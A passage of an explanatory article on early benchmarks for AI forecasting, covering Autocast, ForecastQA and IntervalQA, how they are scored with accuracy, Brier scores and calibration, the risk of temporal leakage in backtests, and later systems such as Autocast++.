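# Autocast and the early benchmarks of AI forecasting

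## Forecasting questions, human crowds and the first machine tests

Autocast is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, that researchers can use to compare how well AI language models forecast world events. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Zou, Xiao and colleagues reported that the best model in the first tests got 65% of yes/no questions right, compared with 92% for the combined forecasts of people on public forecasting platforms. To interpret these percentages, readers need to know where the questions come from, how platforms combine people's forecasts, and how researchers can test a machine on "future" events that have already happened.

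Autocast is about judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of an event by weighing news, knowledge and reasoning. In statistical forecasting, people instead fit a model to a series of past observations, such as monthly unemployment, and use its output as the forecast. That works well when the series is long and conditions stay much the same. People turn to judgmental forecasting when a statistical model alone is not enough, though they may still consult one.

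### From a question to a crowd forecast

A typical question is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), which opened on December 10, 2021. The platform supplied background, including a US intelligence report that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops, and explained how it would decide the answer. To count as an invasion, at least 50,000 Russian troops under Russian insignia had to enter Ukrainian territory, even if they were repelled. The platform counted the separatist-held parts of Donbas, but not Crimea, as Ukrainian territory. It clarified these terms four days after the question opened.

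Participants could then enter a probability and revise it whenever the news changed. 174 people made 736 forecasts, about four each. The question closed on February 28, 2022, ten months early, because the invasion had begun. A question resolves when its answer becomes known and the platform records it under the stated criteria, and this one resolved as "Yes". The final crowd forecast, several days into the war, was 88.53%. It may have stayed below 100% because the criteria called for a troop count and some participants had not updated their forecasts.

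A crowd forecast is the single forecast that a platform computes from many people's forecasts, and it changes over time. On Metaculus, the question *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) drew 1,157 forecasters, and the crowd forecast rose from 35% on December 12 to 52% on January 18, 65% on February 12 and 89% on February 22, just before the invasion, according to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

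The formula for the crowd forecast differs between platforms. Metaculus takes the median, or middle value, and gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open, another of Autocast's sources, takes the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts. In an example from Metaculus's help pages, one forecaster gives 80% and another 60%, so the crowd forecast is 70%. The median drops to 60% when a third forecaster joins at 20%, and then to 50% when the forecaster at 60% withdraws.

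Such a crowd usually beats most of its members. Each person has some separate information and some separate errors, and many of these errors cancel in the combined forecast, though errors that everyone shares remain. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Who predicted 2022* (2023) describes a contest in which 508 people put probabilities on 71 yes/no questions about the coming year, with at most five minutes of research per question. The plain average of all the entries scored at the 84th percentile, level with the contest's median superforecaster, a person selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The combined forecast of the 12 superforecasters who took part reached the 97th percentile. A few individuals beat both averages, though with 508 entries some of them would have done so by luck.

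### Accuracy, the Brier score and calibration

Both headline figures for Autocast are accuracies, meaning the share of questions on which the answer judged most likely was right. Accuracy counts a forecast of 51% the same as a forecast of 99%, so it ignores most of the information in a forecast.

The Brier score keeps it. For yes/no questions it is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over *N* questions:

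Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that eight of ten events happen, and that Ana gave every event a probability of 80% while Ben gave every event 100%. Both were on the right side eight times, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Ana's Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Ben has no error on eight questions and the largest possible error on two, so he scores 0.20. Someone who said 51% every time would also have an accuracy of 80%, but a Brier score of about 0.24, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

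The score is also strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* = *q*.

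Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given 80% should happen about 80% of the time. In this example, Ana is perfectly calibrated and Ben is not. But Ana gave all ten events the same probability, which she could have done knowing only how often such questions resolve "Yes". A forecaster who gave 95% to the eight events that happened and 10% to the two that did not would be slightly worse calibrated than Ana, but would have a better Brier score, 0.004. This is one reason Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that calibration can penalize useful forecasting.

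Papers don't always report Brier scores on the same scale. ForecastQA, the main predecessor of Autocast, sums the squared errors over all the answer options, so its scores run from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question this counts the same error twice, so Ana's 0.16 becomes 0.32, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50. Most later work uses the form that runs from 0 to 1.

### Backtesting and temporal leakage

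The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future, wait, and score the answers. That can take months or years, and the model being tested may be obsolete by then. Researchers therefore use backtesting, which tests a forecaster on past events using only information from before they happened. Zou and colleagues call this retrodiction. It works poorly on people because they can't set aside what they already know. Nobody who knows that the Soviet Union fell can estimate the odds as they looked in 1980 without being influenced by hindsight. A model avoids this problem if its training data end before the events it is asked about.

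A backtest needs dated news, so that researchers can give the model only what a forecaster could have read at the time. It also needs a model trained before the events. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data are supposed to end.

If either condition fails, information from after the forecast date can reach the forecaster, a problem called temporal leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this can happen even if the benchmark question never appears in the training data. For example, a model asked, as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year may have been trained on later reports about its economy.

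Even a faint memory of the outcome can substantially improve a Brier score. In Zhang and Stadie's working model, leaked knowledge moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the distance from the estimate made without it to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by (1 − *w*) and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². For example, a forecast of 40% for an event that then happened scores 0.36. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 70% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

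Date cutoffs are hard to enforce. Paleka and colleagues ran a web search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date, and the second was about the Electoral College. Congress counts the electoral votes on January 6 after a presidential election, but the date became strongly associated with US politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol, so later events seem to have influenced the ranking. Models' stated cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an official cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting in mid-November once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, though they acknowledge that this may have been a good guess.

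Leakage can even come from the choice of questions. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who sees that question in a 2025 backtest and knows it has already resolved can infer that the answer is "No", because the queen would not have turned 100 until 2026.

### ForecastQA

In *FORECASTQA* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Jin, Khanna and colleagues built a large backtest from news text. They collected about 510,000 English-language articles from 2015 to 2019 and showed crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, a random article from 2019. The worker had to write a question that people could have guessed at before the article was published, but not answered with certainty. One question was "Will primary schools in Europe admit non-vaccinated children around September 2019?" Each question had a date, in this case September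 1, 2019, and the model could see only articles from before that date.

Three other workers then checked each question. A majority had to agree that someone could make an educated guess from earlier articles but couldn't be certain of the answer. This step removed 31% of the questions. The final dataset has 10,392 questions, of which 5,903 are yes/no and the rest offer four options.

The models were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Jin and colleagues chose it over stronger successors because those had been trained on text from after the start of 2019, which could have contained the answers. For each question, they used a keyword search to find ten earlier articles and gave them to the model along with the question, a method known as retrieval. They trained the models on 8,210 of the questions and tested them on 1,092 others.

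| Forecaster | Yes/no questions | Four-option questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 48.6% | 25.3% | 37.8% |
| Large BERT, no articles | 67.3% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Best BERT-based model, with articles | 70.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Humans, same retrieved articles | 74.6% | 64.9% | 71.2% |
| Humans, date-limited Google search | 81.3% | 77.4% | 79.4% |

The gap of about 19 points given in the abstract is between the best model and people who could search Google. When people were given the same ten articles as the model, the gap was 11 points overall and only about four on yes/no questions. The articles helped the models little, raising the large BERT's score by 2.5 points over its score with the question alone.

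The models look worse by Brier score. The most accurate one scored 0.537 on yes/no questions, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. It picked the right side 70% of the time but was so overconfident that always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.50. The large BERT without articles had the best overall Brier score.

Jin and colleagues also checked that the questions had findable answers. When they gave a smaller BERT the article the worker had used to write each question, its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 76.9%, so reading was not the main obstacle. In a sample of 50 errors by the best baseline, they traced 28% to irrelevant articles, 24% to misuse of relevant ones and 32% to a lack of common sense or world knowledge. One question was about what the German government would back with a $60 billion package. The model had retrieved a story about Angela Merkel's health and chose health care, but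 the correct answer was climate policy.

The human figures come from only seven graduate students in computer science, who answered 150 of the test questions after the events had happened. The researchers took a majority vote on each question. They told the students to ignore anything they knew about the outcome and to skip a question if they could not. On average, the students skipped 28.3%. Skipping guards against remembered answers, but a student may half-remember an outcome without noticing, and the students and the models did not face quite the same questions. Even without these problems, a sample of 150 leaves an uncertainty of six or seven percentage points either way.

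Zou and colleagues objected to ForecastQA's retrospective baseline and to its questions. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions had no forecasting experience, and many of the questions were ambiguous or made no sense without the source article. One asked "how many people will the Representative of an internet speak to"; another, "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" The checking step tested whether a question was guessable, a weaker requirement than a forecasting platform's written criteria. Writing questions from news stories also creates shortcuts, because news favors things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that in one later dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers could exploit such shortcuts to get more than 80% of yes/no questions right. Shortcuts may also account for some of BERT's 67% score without any articles.

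### GPT-3 on Metaculus questions

Questions from a real platform avoid the trouble with wording. In May 2022, Kirk Bonde's *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions* tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, on all 788 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved unambiguously. Bonde showed the model three worked examples, then asked for a likelihood in percent. It gave a readable number for 770 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.33, against 0.19 for the Metaculus crowd. Picking every probability at random between 0 and 100% gives an expected score of one third.

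Zou and colleagues note that Kirk Bonde did not filter the questions by date, so some of the answers could have been in GPT-3's training data. If the model had done well, nobody could have told whether it was forecasting or recalling the answers. The possible leak also makes the poor score harder to explain, which is why the score surprised Kirk Bonde. Kirk Bonde suspected that GPT-3 had trouble expressing a belief as a number, or that the prompt confused it. One reader suggested skipping the percentages and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word after the question.

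## How Autocast and IntervalQA worked, and what the models scored

Autocast combined questions from real forecasting platforms, like those Kirk Bonde had used, with a dated news archive like ForecastQA's. Zou and colleagues collected every question they could get from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, a platform run by a research center at Georgetown University. They ended up with 6,707 questions, of which 3,722 had resolved. Politics made up 31% of the questions, while social issues, science and technology, and economics each made up about a fifth.

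The questions come in three types. Just over half of the resolved ones are yes/no questions, which the dataset labels true/false. One asked whether a Tesla car would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021 (it did not). Multiple-choice questions have up to 12 options. One asked how many US Supreme Court seats would become vacant in 2021 (none). The answer to a numerical question is a quantity or a date, such as the day the US-Canada border would reopen (November 8, 2021).

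Each question comes with its background, resolution criteria, opening and closing dates, and links that participants posted. The dataset also has the crowd forecast for each day the question was open, so researchers can see how the forecast changed as news arrived. The news articles come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Zou and colleagues took more than 200 gigabytes of articles published between 2016 and mid-2022 and sorted them by date, as a backtest requires.

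### Splitting the questions by date

Zou and colleagues split the questions by date. Those that had closed or resolved before May 11, 2021 went into the training set, from which the model learns, and later ones went into the test set, which is held back and runs to mid-2022. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, but in forecasting that would leak answers. A model trained on a question about whether President Biden would pass a stimulus package would have a strong hint about who won the 2020 election. T5, the Google language model behind most of their systems, had learned from text written before 2020, so it could not have read about the outcomes.

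Splitting the questions by date also makes the test set differ from the training set. The "social" category, which includes COVID-19, makes up 12.6% of the training questions and 28.2% of the test questions. Human forecasters face the same difficulty, because the future differs from the past in some ways.

Zou and colleagues also added a negated copy of each yes/no question, so that "Will the border reopen by June?" would be paired with a question asking whether it will stay closed. They used a version of GPT-3 to write the copies, checked them by hand, and reversed the answers and the crowd forecasts. The copies balance the answers, which otherwise lean towards "No" because forecasting platforms often ask about dramatic events that don't happen. On Metaculus, only about 30% of yes/no questions resolve "Yes", according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*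 (2026), so always answering "No" to such questions would be about 70% accurate. With the negated copies included, it is about 50% accurate.

The copies raised the test set from 907 questions to 1,292 items (775 yes/no, 176 multiple-choice and 341 numerical) and the training set from 2,815 to 4,411. The copies add no new events, so the 775 yes/no items cover only about 390 separate questions.

### Models without news

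Zou and colleagues tested two kinds of model that had to answer from the question alone. One was UnifiedQA-v2, a general question-answering model that they did not train on forecasting questions. It could not handle numerical questions, so they used the random-guessing result for those.

The researchers fine-tuned T5, which had already learned from a large body of general text, by training it further on the Autocast training set, going through the set ten times. For numerical questions, they added an output layer that produces a number instead of words. Both models came in three sizes, with 0.2, 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

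### FiD Static and FiD Temporal

The other two systems used news articles. FiD Static first ranked articles with BM25, a search method that scores each article by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and ignoring word order. A cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and an article together, then reranked the results by relevance. The system searched each day's news separately while the question was open, pooled the results, and kept the ten articles with the highest scores over the whole period. It cut each article to at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words.

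The system read the ten articles using Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. T5 has an encoder, which turns text into numerical representations, and a decoder, which produces an answer from them. In FiD, the encoder processes each article separately, together with the question. The decoder then uses all ten representations at once, so it can combine facts from different articles. Encoding the articles separately also saves computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of articles. It would grow with the square of that number if the encoder read them as one long text.

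FiD Static makes a single forecast from the whole set of articles. FiD Temporal makes one forecast a day, as people on a forecasting platform can. It takes only the top article from each day and uses the trained FiD Static model to turn that article into a numerical summary. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, receives these summaries in date order and updates its forecast after each one. Questions in the dataset stay open for 130 days on average (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023, *AutoCast++*), so FiD Temporal typically uses far more articles than FiD Static's ten.

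FiD Temporal was also trained on the crowd's forecasts. Its target for each day was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. If the crowd gave an event a 30% chance on some day and the event later happened, the target for that day was (30 + 100)/2 = 65%. If the crowd rose to 80% a month later, the target rose to 90%. Zou and colleagues hoped that changes in the crowd forecast would teach the model how to respond to new evidence, which the final outcome alone can't do. They averaged the training error over the days of each question so that long-running questions did not count for more than short ones.

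### The results

The results are accuracies for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and average errors for numerical questions. These errors are measured on a scale from 0 to 100 that covers the range of answers each question allows, and the scale can be logarithmic. If a question has a logarithmic scale with answers from 1 to 500,000, for example, the middle of the scale is about 700. An error of 20 points then means the answer is wrong by a factor of about 14, and an error of 8.5 points means a factor of about three.

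Zou and colleagues combined the three results into one score:

Combined score = (yes/no accuracy + multiple-choice accuracy − numerical error)/2

A perfect forecaster would score 100. The table lists the T5 model with the best combined score, along with the largest version of each system that read news. The crowd's results are based on its last forecast before each question closed.

| Forecaster | Parameters | Yes/no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Numerical error | Combined score |
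| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human crowd | – | 92.4% | 81.0% | 8.5 | 82.5 |
| FiD Static | 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 35.8% | 19.9 | 40.6 |
| FiD Temporal | 4.3 billion | 62.9% | 36.9% | 19.5 | 40.1 |
| T5, no news | 0.8 billion | 60.0% | 29.1% | 21.7 | 33.7 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 22.1% | 34.5 | 18.8 |

FiD Static, the best model, scores (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9)/2, or about 40.6, and the crowd scores (92.4 + 81.0 − 8.5)/2, or about 82.5. Random guessing scores 18.8, so FiD Static closed about a third of the gap between chance and the crowd (21.8 of 63.7 points). It did worst on multiple-choice questions, where it closed less than a quarter of the gap, and best on numerical ones, where it closed more than half.

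Even a third may overstate how well the model did, because random guessing is easy to beat. For numerical questions, Zou and colleagues drew the random guesses evenly from the whole permitted range. Always guessing the middle of the range would have done better, with an average error of 31 points at most. The smallest T5 model, without any news, had an error of 20.5, almost as low as FiD Static's 19.9. Most of the improvement over chance on these questions therefore seems to come from learning where answers usually fall within the range.

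The yes/no questions have a similar weakness. Adding negated copies prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "No", but a model that can recognize negated questions could still answer "No" to every original and "Yes" to every copy. If 30% of the originals resolved "Yes", as on Metaculus, it would be right about 70% of the time without using any information about the events. The share in Autocast's test set may have been different, and nobody has shown that the models used this rule, but it could help explain how T5 got 60% without news articles.

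### What news and model size added

Without news, larger T5 models were no better at forecasting, with combined scores of 32.4, 33.7 and 32.5 from smallest to largest. FiD Static, which is essentially T5 with articles, rose from 33.5 to 37.4 to 40.6. News added about one point to the smallest model's score and eight points to the largest's. Zou and colleagues concluded that larger models learn to extract more of the relevant information from articles. UnifiedQA also improved with size, from 17.2 to 22.8, but stayed close to chance.

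Some of these differences are small for a test of this size. FiD Static's yes/no accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points, if the model tended to answer both versions of a question consistently. The margin for its multiple-choice accuracy, measured on 176 questions, is about seven points. The steady rise across three model sizes is better evidence than any single comparison. The results were also reproducible. When Yan and colleagues retrained the two smaller FiD Static models with a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, the yes/no and multiple-choice accuracies came within half a point of the originals, and the numerical errors were one or two points lower.

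Learning from the crowd's daily forecasts improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the three sizes, FiD Temporal scored 37.8 and FiD Static 37.2, but the largest FiD Static model had the best score of all. Each FiD Temporal system was also bigger than its FiD Static counterpart, because it needed GPT-2 in addition to a trained FiD Static model.

The crowd's forecasts made a much larger difference to calibration. Zou and colleagues measured calibration on the yes/no and multiple-choice test questions. They put forecasts with similar probabilities into groups of 50 and compared the stated probabilities in each group with the share of forecasts that came true. If a model gave about 90% to 50 answers and only 30 were right, that group would be off by 30 percentage points. The overall calibration error was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd.

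FiD Static's calibration error of 40% is very poor. It was right on about 60% of these questions, so a model with its accuracy would get about the same error by putting nearly 100% on every answer. Its training may have encouraged this, since it learned only from outcomes, which either happened or did not, while FiD Temporal's targets often lay in between. The crowd's 8% is not far from the best that anyone could expect with groups this small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance each, the share that happen will typically differ from 80% by about five points through luck. Calibration does not affect the combined score, because accuracy is calculated without using confidence.

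### IntervalQA

For numerical questions, Autocast tests only a single best guess. This is a poor way to forecast a quantity like the number of COVID-19 cases worldwide in a coming year, which could plausibly vary by a factor of ten. A more useful forecast gives a range and the probability that the answer will fall inside it. But Autocast's training set has only 471 numerical questions, too few to teach a model to give such ranges for answers that run from single digits to billions.

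Zou and colleagues therefore built a companion dataset, IntervalQA, from existing questions. They searched seven sources for questions with numerical answers, including trivia collections, Jeopardy, school arithmetic, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD and a calibration quiz from the careers organization 80,000 Hours. They describe the dataset as having about 30,000 questions, which is close to the size of the training set alone (32,200). Another 3,443 questions were for checks during development (validation), and 6,170 were for the final test. The answers are fixed facts or results of calculations, not forecasts, and the task is to judge how uncertain one's own estimate is.

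The models had to give ten intervals for each question, at confidence levels of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. The design guarantees that a 95% interval is never narrower than a 50% interval for the same question. The model first gives a point estimate, then a non-negative distance below it and another above it, which set the 50% interval. For each higher level, it adds a further distance on each side. The distances above and below can differ, so the model can allow more room for a surprisingly high answer than for a surprisingly low one.

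Because the answers vary so much in size, the models learned to predict the answers' logarithms. In base 10, an estimate of 1,000 becomes 3. If the first distances are 0.2 below and 0.3 above that, the 50% interval runs from 2.8 to 3.3, or about 630 to 2,000. Extending it by 0.05 below and 0.1 above gives a 55% interval of about 560 to 2,500.

Training minimized a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is, with three parts:

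Loss = *L*(point) + *L*(boundary) + 0.01 × *L*(length)

The first part is the squared error of the point estimate. The boundary part penalizes a lower limit above the true answer or an upper limit below it, by the square of the distance. The length part penalizes wide intervals, since a model could otherwise avoid the boundary penalty by making every interval enormous. At each confidence level, only the boundary or the length penalty applies at a time. For example, if 70% of the answers in a training batch fall inside the 80% intervals, the boundary penalty applies and pushes the limits outward, while if 85% fall inside, the length penalty applies and pulls them inward.

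Calibration is harder to measure here than for yes/no questions. A model's 80% intervals might contain every small answer but only 60% of the large ones. If the two groups were equally big, the overall share would be exactly 80%, and the model would look perfect. Zou and colleagues therefore sorted the test questions by the size of the true answer and divided them into *b* bins with equal numbers of questions. For confidence level *c*, they compared *c* with the share *p*ᵢ of answers inside the intervals in each bin:

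Error at level *c* = √[(1/*b*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *c*)²]

In this example, the two bins are each off by 20 percentage points, so the error is 20%. The final figure is the average over the ten confidence levels.

They tested four sizes of DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft language model much smaller than the largest ones in the Autocast tests.

| Parameters | Median error of point estimate | Median interval length | Calibration error |
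| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 million | 20.8 | 2,072 | 19.1% |
| 44 million | 20.3 | 1,116 | 16.6% |
| 86 million | 19.6 | 763 | 16.9% |
| 304 million | 18.1 | 305 | 13.5% |

The lengths mix years, counts and sums of money, so they are useful only for comparing the models. The largest model's intervals were about 85% shorter than the smallest model's, and its calibration was better, although calibration worsened slightly between the two middle sizes. This is a real improvement, since shorter intervals would normally miss more answers. But an error of 13.5% means that 80% intervals might contain about two thirds of the answers in one size range and well over 90% in another. The measure does not show whether the intervals were generally too narrow or too wide.

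IntervalQA has no human baseline, so it doesn't measure the gap between models and people. Autocast's crowd forecasts can't serve as one because the forecasters answered different questions.

Later tests of much stronger models found that their intervals were too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Across several small commercial models, intervals that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely raised the share of answers that fell inside the intervals. GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals contained 63% of the answers, and its 99% intervals contained 64%.

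Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) revived interval forecasting in *QuantSightBench*. They gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions about events that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, along with a tool for searching earlier news. No model's 90% intervals contained 90% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%.

IntervalQA reports interval length and misses separately, and also combines them in one score. The score adds the interval's length to a penalty for any answer outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the interval missed. Length and distance are both measured on a logarithmic scale so that questions with huge answers do not dominate. By this score, GPT-5.1 clearly beat GPT-5.4, even though its intervals contained slightly fewer answers (74.6%). The size of the answer still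 made a large difference. Most models' intervals contained the truth more than 80% of the time for answers between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% for answers above 100,000.

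## What the gap measured, and the first attempts to close it

On yes/no questions, Autocast's best model trailed the crowd by 27 percentage points. Zou and colleagues calculated the crowd's 92.4% from its last forecast before each question closed. By then participants had often followed the news for weeks or months, and the answer could already be mostly known. If a question asks whether something will happen by December 31 and it hasn't happened by December 30, "No" is close to certain.

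Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on when it was made. In December 2021 the Metaculus crowd put the chance of an invasion of Ukraine at 35%, which would be scored as wrong, but by the following February it had moved to 89% and would be scored as right. Autocast's human baseline always uses late forecasts like the February one.

The models also had late information, because Zou and colleagues let them read news up to the day a question closed or resolved. On questions that had been open for at least two months, the crowd's score rose steadily towards resolution, and so did that of the two largest FiD Temporal models combined. Yan and colleagues later found that the crowd's accuracy typically rises fastest near the end of a question, so the last forecast comes after the steepest improvement.

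One of their examples shows how little forecasting may be left by then. The question was how many hurricanes of Category 4 or above would occur in the Atlantic between July 5 and November 30, 2019, and the answer was two. Their system found a November 29 article headlined "A fierce Atlantic hurricane season is just about over". It reported three major hurricanes (Category 3 or above), two of them Category 5, and said that forecasters expected no more storms that month. The only thing left to find out was whether the third hurricane had reached Category 4. Someone answering in July would have faced a much harder problem. This question predates Autocast's test period, but the same rule about news applied to the test questions.

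The gap therefore partly measures how well people and models found and used late news. People had a big advantage because they could search the whole web, read articles in full and follow links that other participants had posted. FiD Static had only ten shortened articles from one archive. If none of them contained the decisive report, the model had to guess, while someone in the crowd had probably seen it.

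### How much could be luck

A small test can also produce gaps by chance. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

FiD Static's score of 65.4% has a margin of error of 3.3 points if all 775 yes/no items count as separate questions. But many are negated copies of other items, and only 390 remain without them. If a model always gets both versions right or both wrong, the copies add no information, and the margin is 4.7 points. It could be larger, because many questions were about the same developments, such as the pandemic, and a model that got one wrong would tend to get others wrong.

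The gap to the crowd is far too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 2.6 points for the crowd's score and about 5.4 points for the gap, so the gap is probably between 22 and 32 points.

Many differences between models are less certain. The three sizes of FiD Static scored 62.0%, 64.1% and 65.4%, a spread of 3.4 points. The largest beat T5 without news by 5.4 points, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly seven points. These margins are cautious because the models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, but it requires each model's individual answers as well as its total score.

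### Autocast++

Yan and colleagues thought the main problem was how systems chose and handled articles. Their system, Autocast++, kept FiD Static's method of reading ten articles but changed what it read.

The system first used BM25 to find 50 candidate articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then rated each article's relevance to the question several times on a scale from 0 to 4. The system divided the average rating by 4 to get a relevance score. One question was whether Apple would release an iMac with Apple's own chips in 2021. An article about signs of such a computer in Apple's software got a 4 every time, so its score was 1. An article about an upcoming Apple event got 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1, which average 2.4, so its score was 0.6.

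The system multiplied each article's relevance by a recency score, which was based on how quickly the crowd's accuracy usually rose at the stage of a question when the article was published. This favored late articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the ten highest-scoring articles, and the T5-based model made its forecast from the summaries.

Yan and colleagues also changed the training. They divided the scale for numerical answers into ranges, so that the model only had to pick a range, and added an "alignment loss", a penalty that pushed the model's confidence at each date towards the probability the crowd had given the correct answer.

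To find out which changes helped, they tested them separately on the smallest model:

| Version (0.2 billion parameters) | Yes/no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Numerical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD Static | 62.0% | 29.6% | 24.5 |
| FiD Static with alignment loss | 62.5% | 31.2% | 23.5 |
| FiD Static with numerical ranges | 62.1% | 29.6% | 23.2 |
| Ranges and relevance ranking | 64.7% | 39.8% | 21.2 |
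| Ranges, relevance and recency ranking | 65.8% | 42.4% | 20.2 |
| Ranges and summaries | 65.7% | 42.3% | 19.8 |
| Full Autocast++ | 66.7% | 43.8% | 19.8 |

Either summaries or better ranking alone produced most of the improvement. Combining them added little, perhaps because both mainly remove irrelevant text. The alignment loss made almost no difference to the full system. Supplying more articles didn't help much either. In a test with ranked and summarized news, multiple-choice accuracy was 42.1% with ten articles, 42.8% with 30 and 40.2% with 100.

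The largest Autocast++ model got 67.9% of yes/no questions and 44.1% of multiple-choice questions right, with a numerical error of 19.8. Its combined score was 46.1, compared with 40.6 for FiD Static and 82.5 for the crowd, so it closed about an eighth of the gap between FiD Static and the crowd. The yes/no gain of 2.5 points is well within the margin of error. The multiple-choice gain of 8.3 points, about 15 questions, could also be partly luck. The evidence is stronger for the smallest model, whose multiple-choice accuracy rose by 14 points, more than the margin of error of about ten.

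Even the smallest Autocast++ model beat the largest FiD Static model, which led Yan and colleagues to suggest that size may not be the main factor in forecasting. But their parameter counts leave out GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rated and summarized the news articles. Using it also risked temporal leakage. OpenAI gave the model's knowledge cutoff as September 2021, about four months into Autocast's test period, so knowledge of some outcomes could have influenced its output.

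### The prize competition

In 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter also announced a competition based on Autocast, with $625,000 in prizes for closing the gap, including $100,000 for a warm-up round that would end on February 10, 2023. The official competition page (Autocast, 2022) gives a start date of September 14, 2022 and an end date of April 17, 2023, two months later than announced.

The funding was uncertain while the competition was running. On its forum, the user hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding* whether any of the money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently gone bankrupt. The organizers replied in January 2023 that they were waiting for a decision from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They said that, if necessary, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, would pay for one round, which they now put at $125,000.

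The organizers don't seem to have published any winners or final scores. The best available account is a single sentence in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which says that no machine learning system came close to human forecasters. It cites only the original Autocast paper, which came out before the competition ended, but Jacob Steinhardt coauthored both papers and was in a good position to know the outcome.

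### How Autocast expired

Autocast's test questions had all resolved by mid-2022, and newer language models were soon trained on data from after that date, which could include the answers. Yan and colleagues left newer models out of their comparison for this reason. Researchers could either test only old models on these questions or collect new questions.

Zou and colleagues had planned for this, calling Autocast a "living dataset" and promising to add questions periodically. Some of the dataset's unresolved questions could also have served as test questions later. But it is unclear whether they ever released an update. Yan and colleagues still used the original test set in 2023, and Halawi and colleagues built a new one because models' cutoffs had moved past 2022.

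### A new test in 2024

Halawi and colleagues collected 48,754 questions from five platforms. Three of the platforms were Autocast's sources (CSET Foretell had become INFER), and the other two were the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold. After removing questions that were badly defined, too personal or little used, they had 5,516 yes/no questions. The 914 test questions all opened in June 2023 or later, after the stated cutoffs of the models they tested, though later researchers found that leakage was still possible.

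The comparison between the system and the crowd used up to five dates per question, rather than only the last crowd forecast. The dates were spaced increasingly far apart. For a question scheduled to stay open for 101 days, they fell about 3, 6, 16, 40 and 100 days after it opened. On each date, the system could use only news published by then.

They based the dates on the planned closing date because dates based on the actual resolution date could have given a forecaster a clue to the answer. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolves early only if it happens. The researchers dropped any dates after resolution, which left 86% of the dates.

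Their system had three stages:

- **Finding news.** A language model wrote search queries, partly by breaking the question into smaller ones. For an election, these might cover campaign money and the economy as well as polls. GPT-3.5 Turbo then filtered and summarized the articles, and the system kept the 15 most relevant summaries.
- **Reasoning.** GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, restated the question, gave arguments for and against, weighed them, and checked whether its first estimate was too confident. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 did its own reasoning without these instructions.
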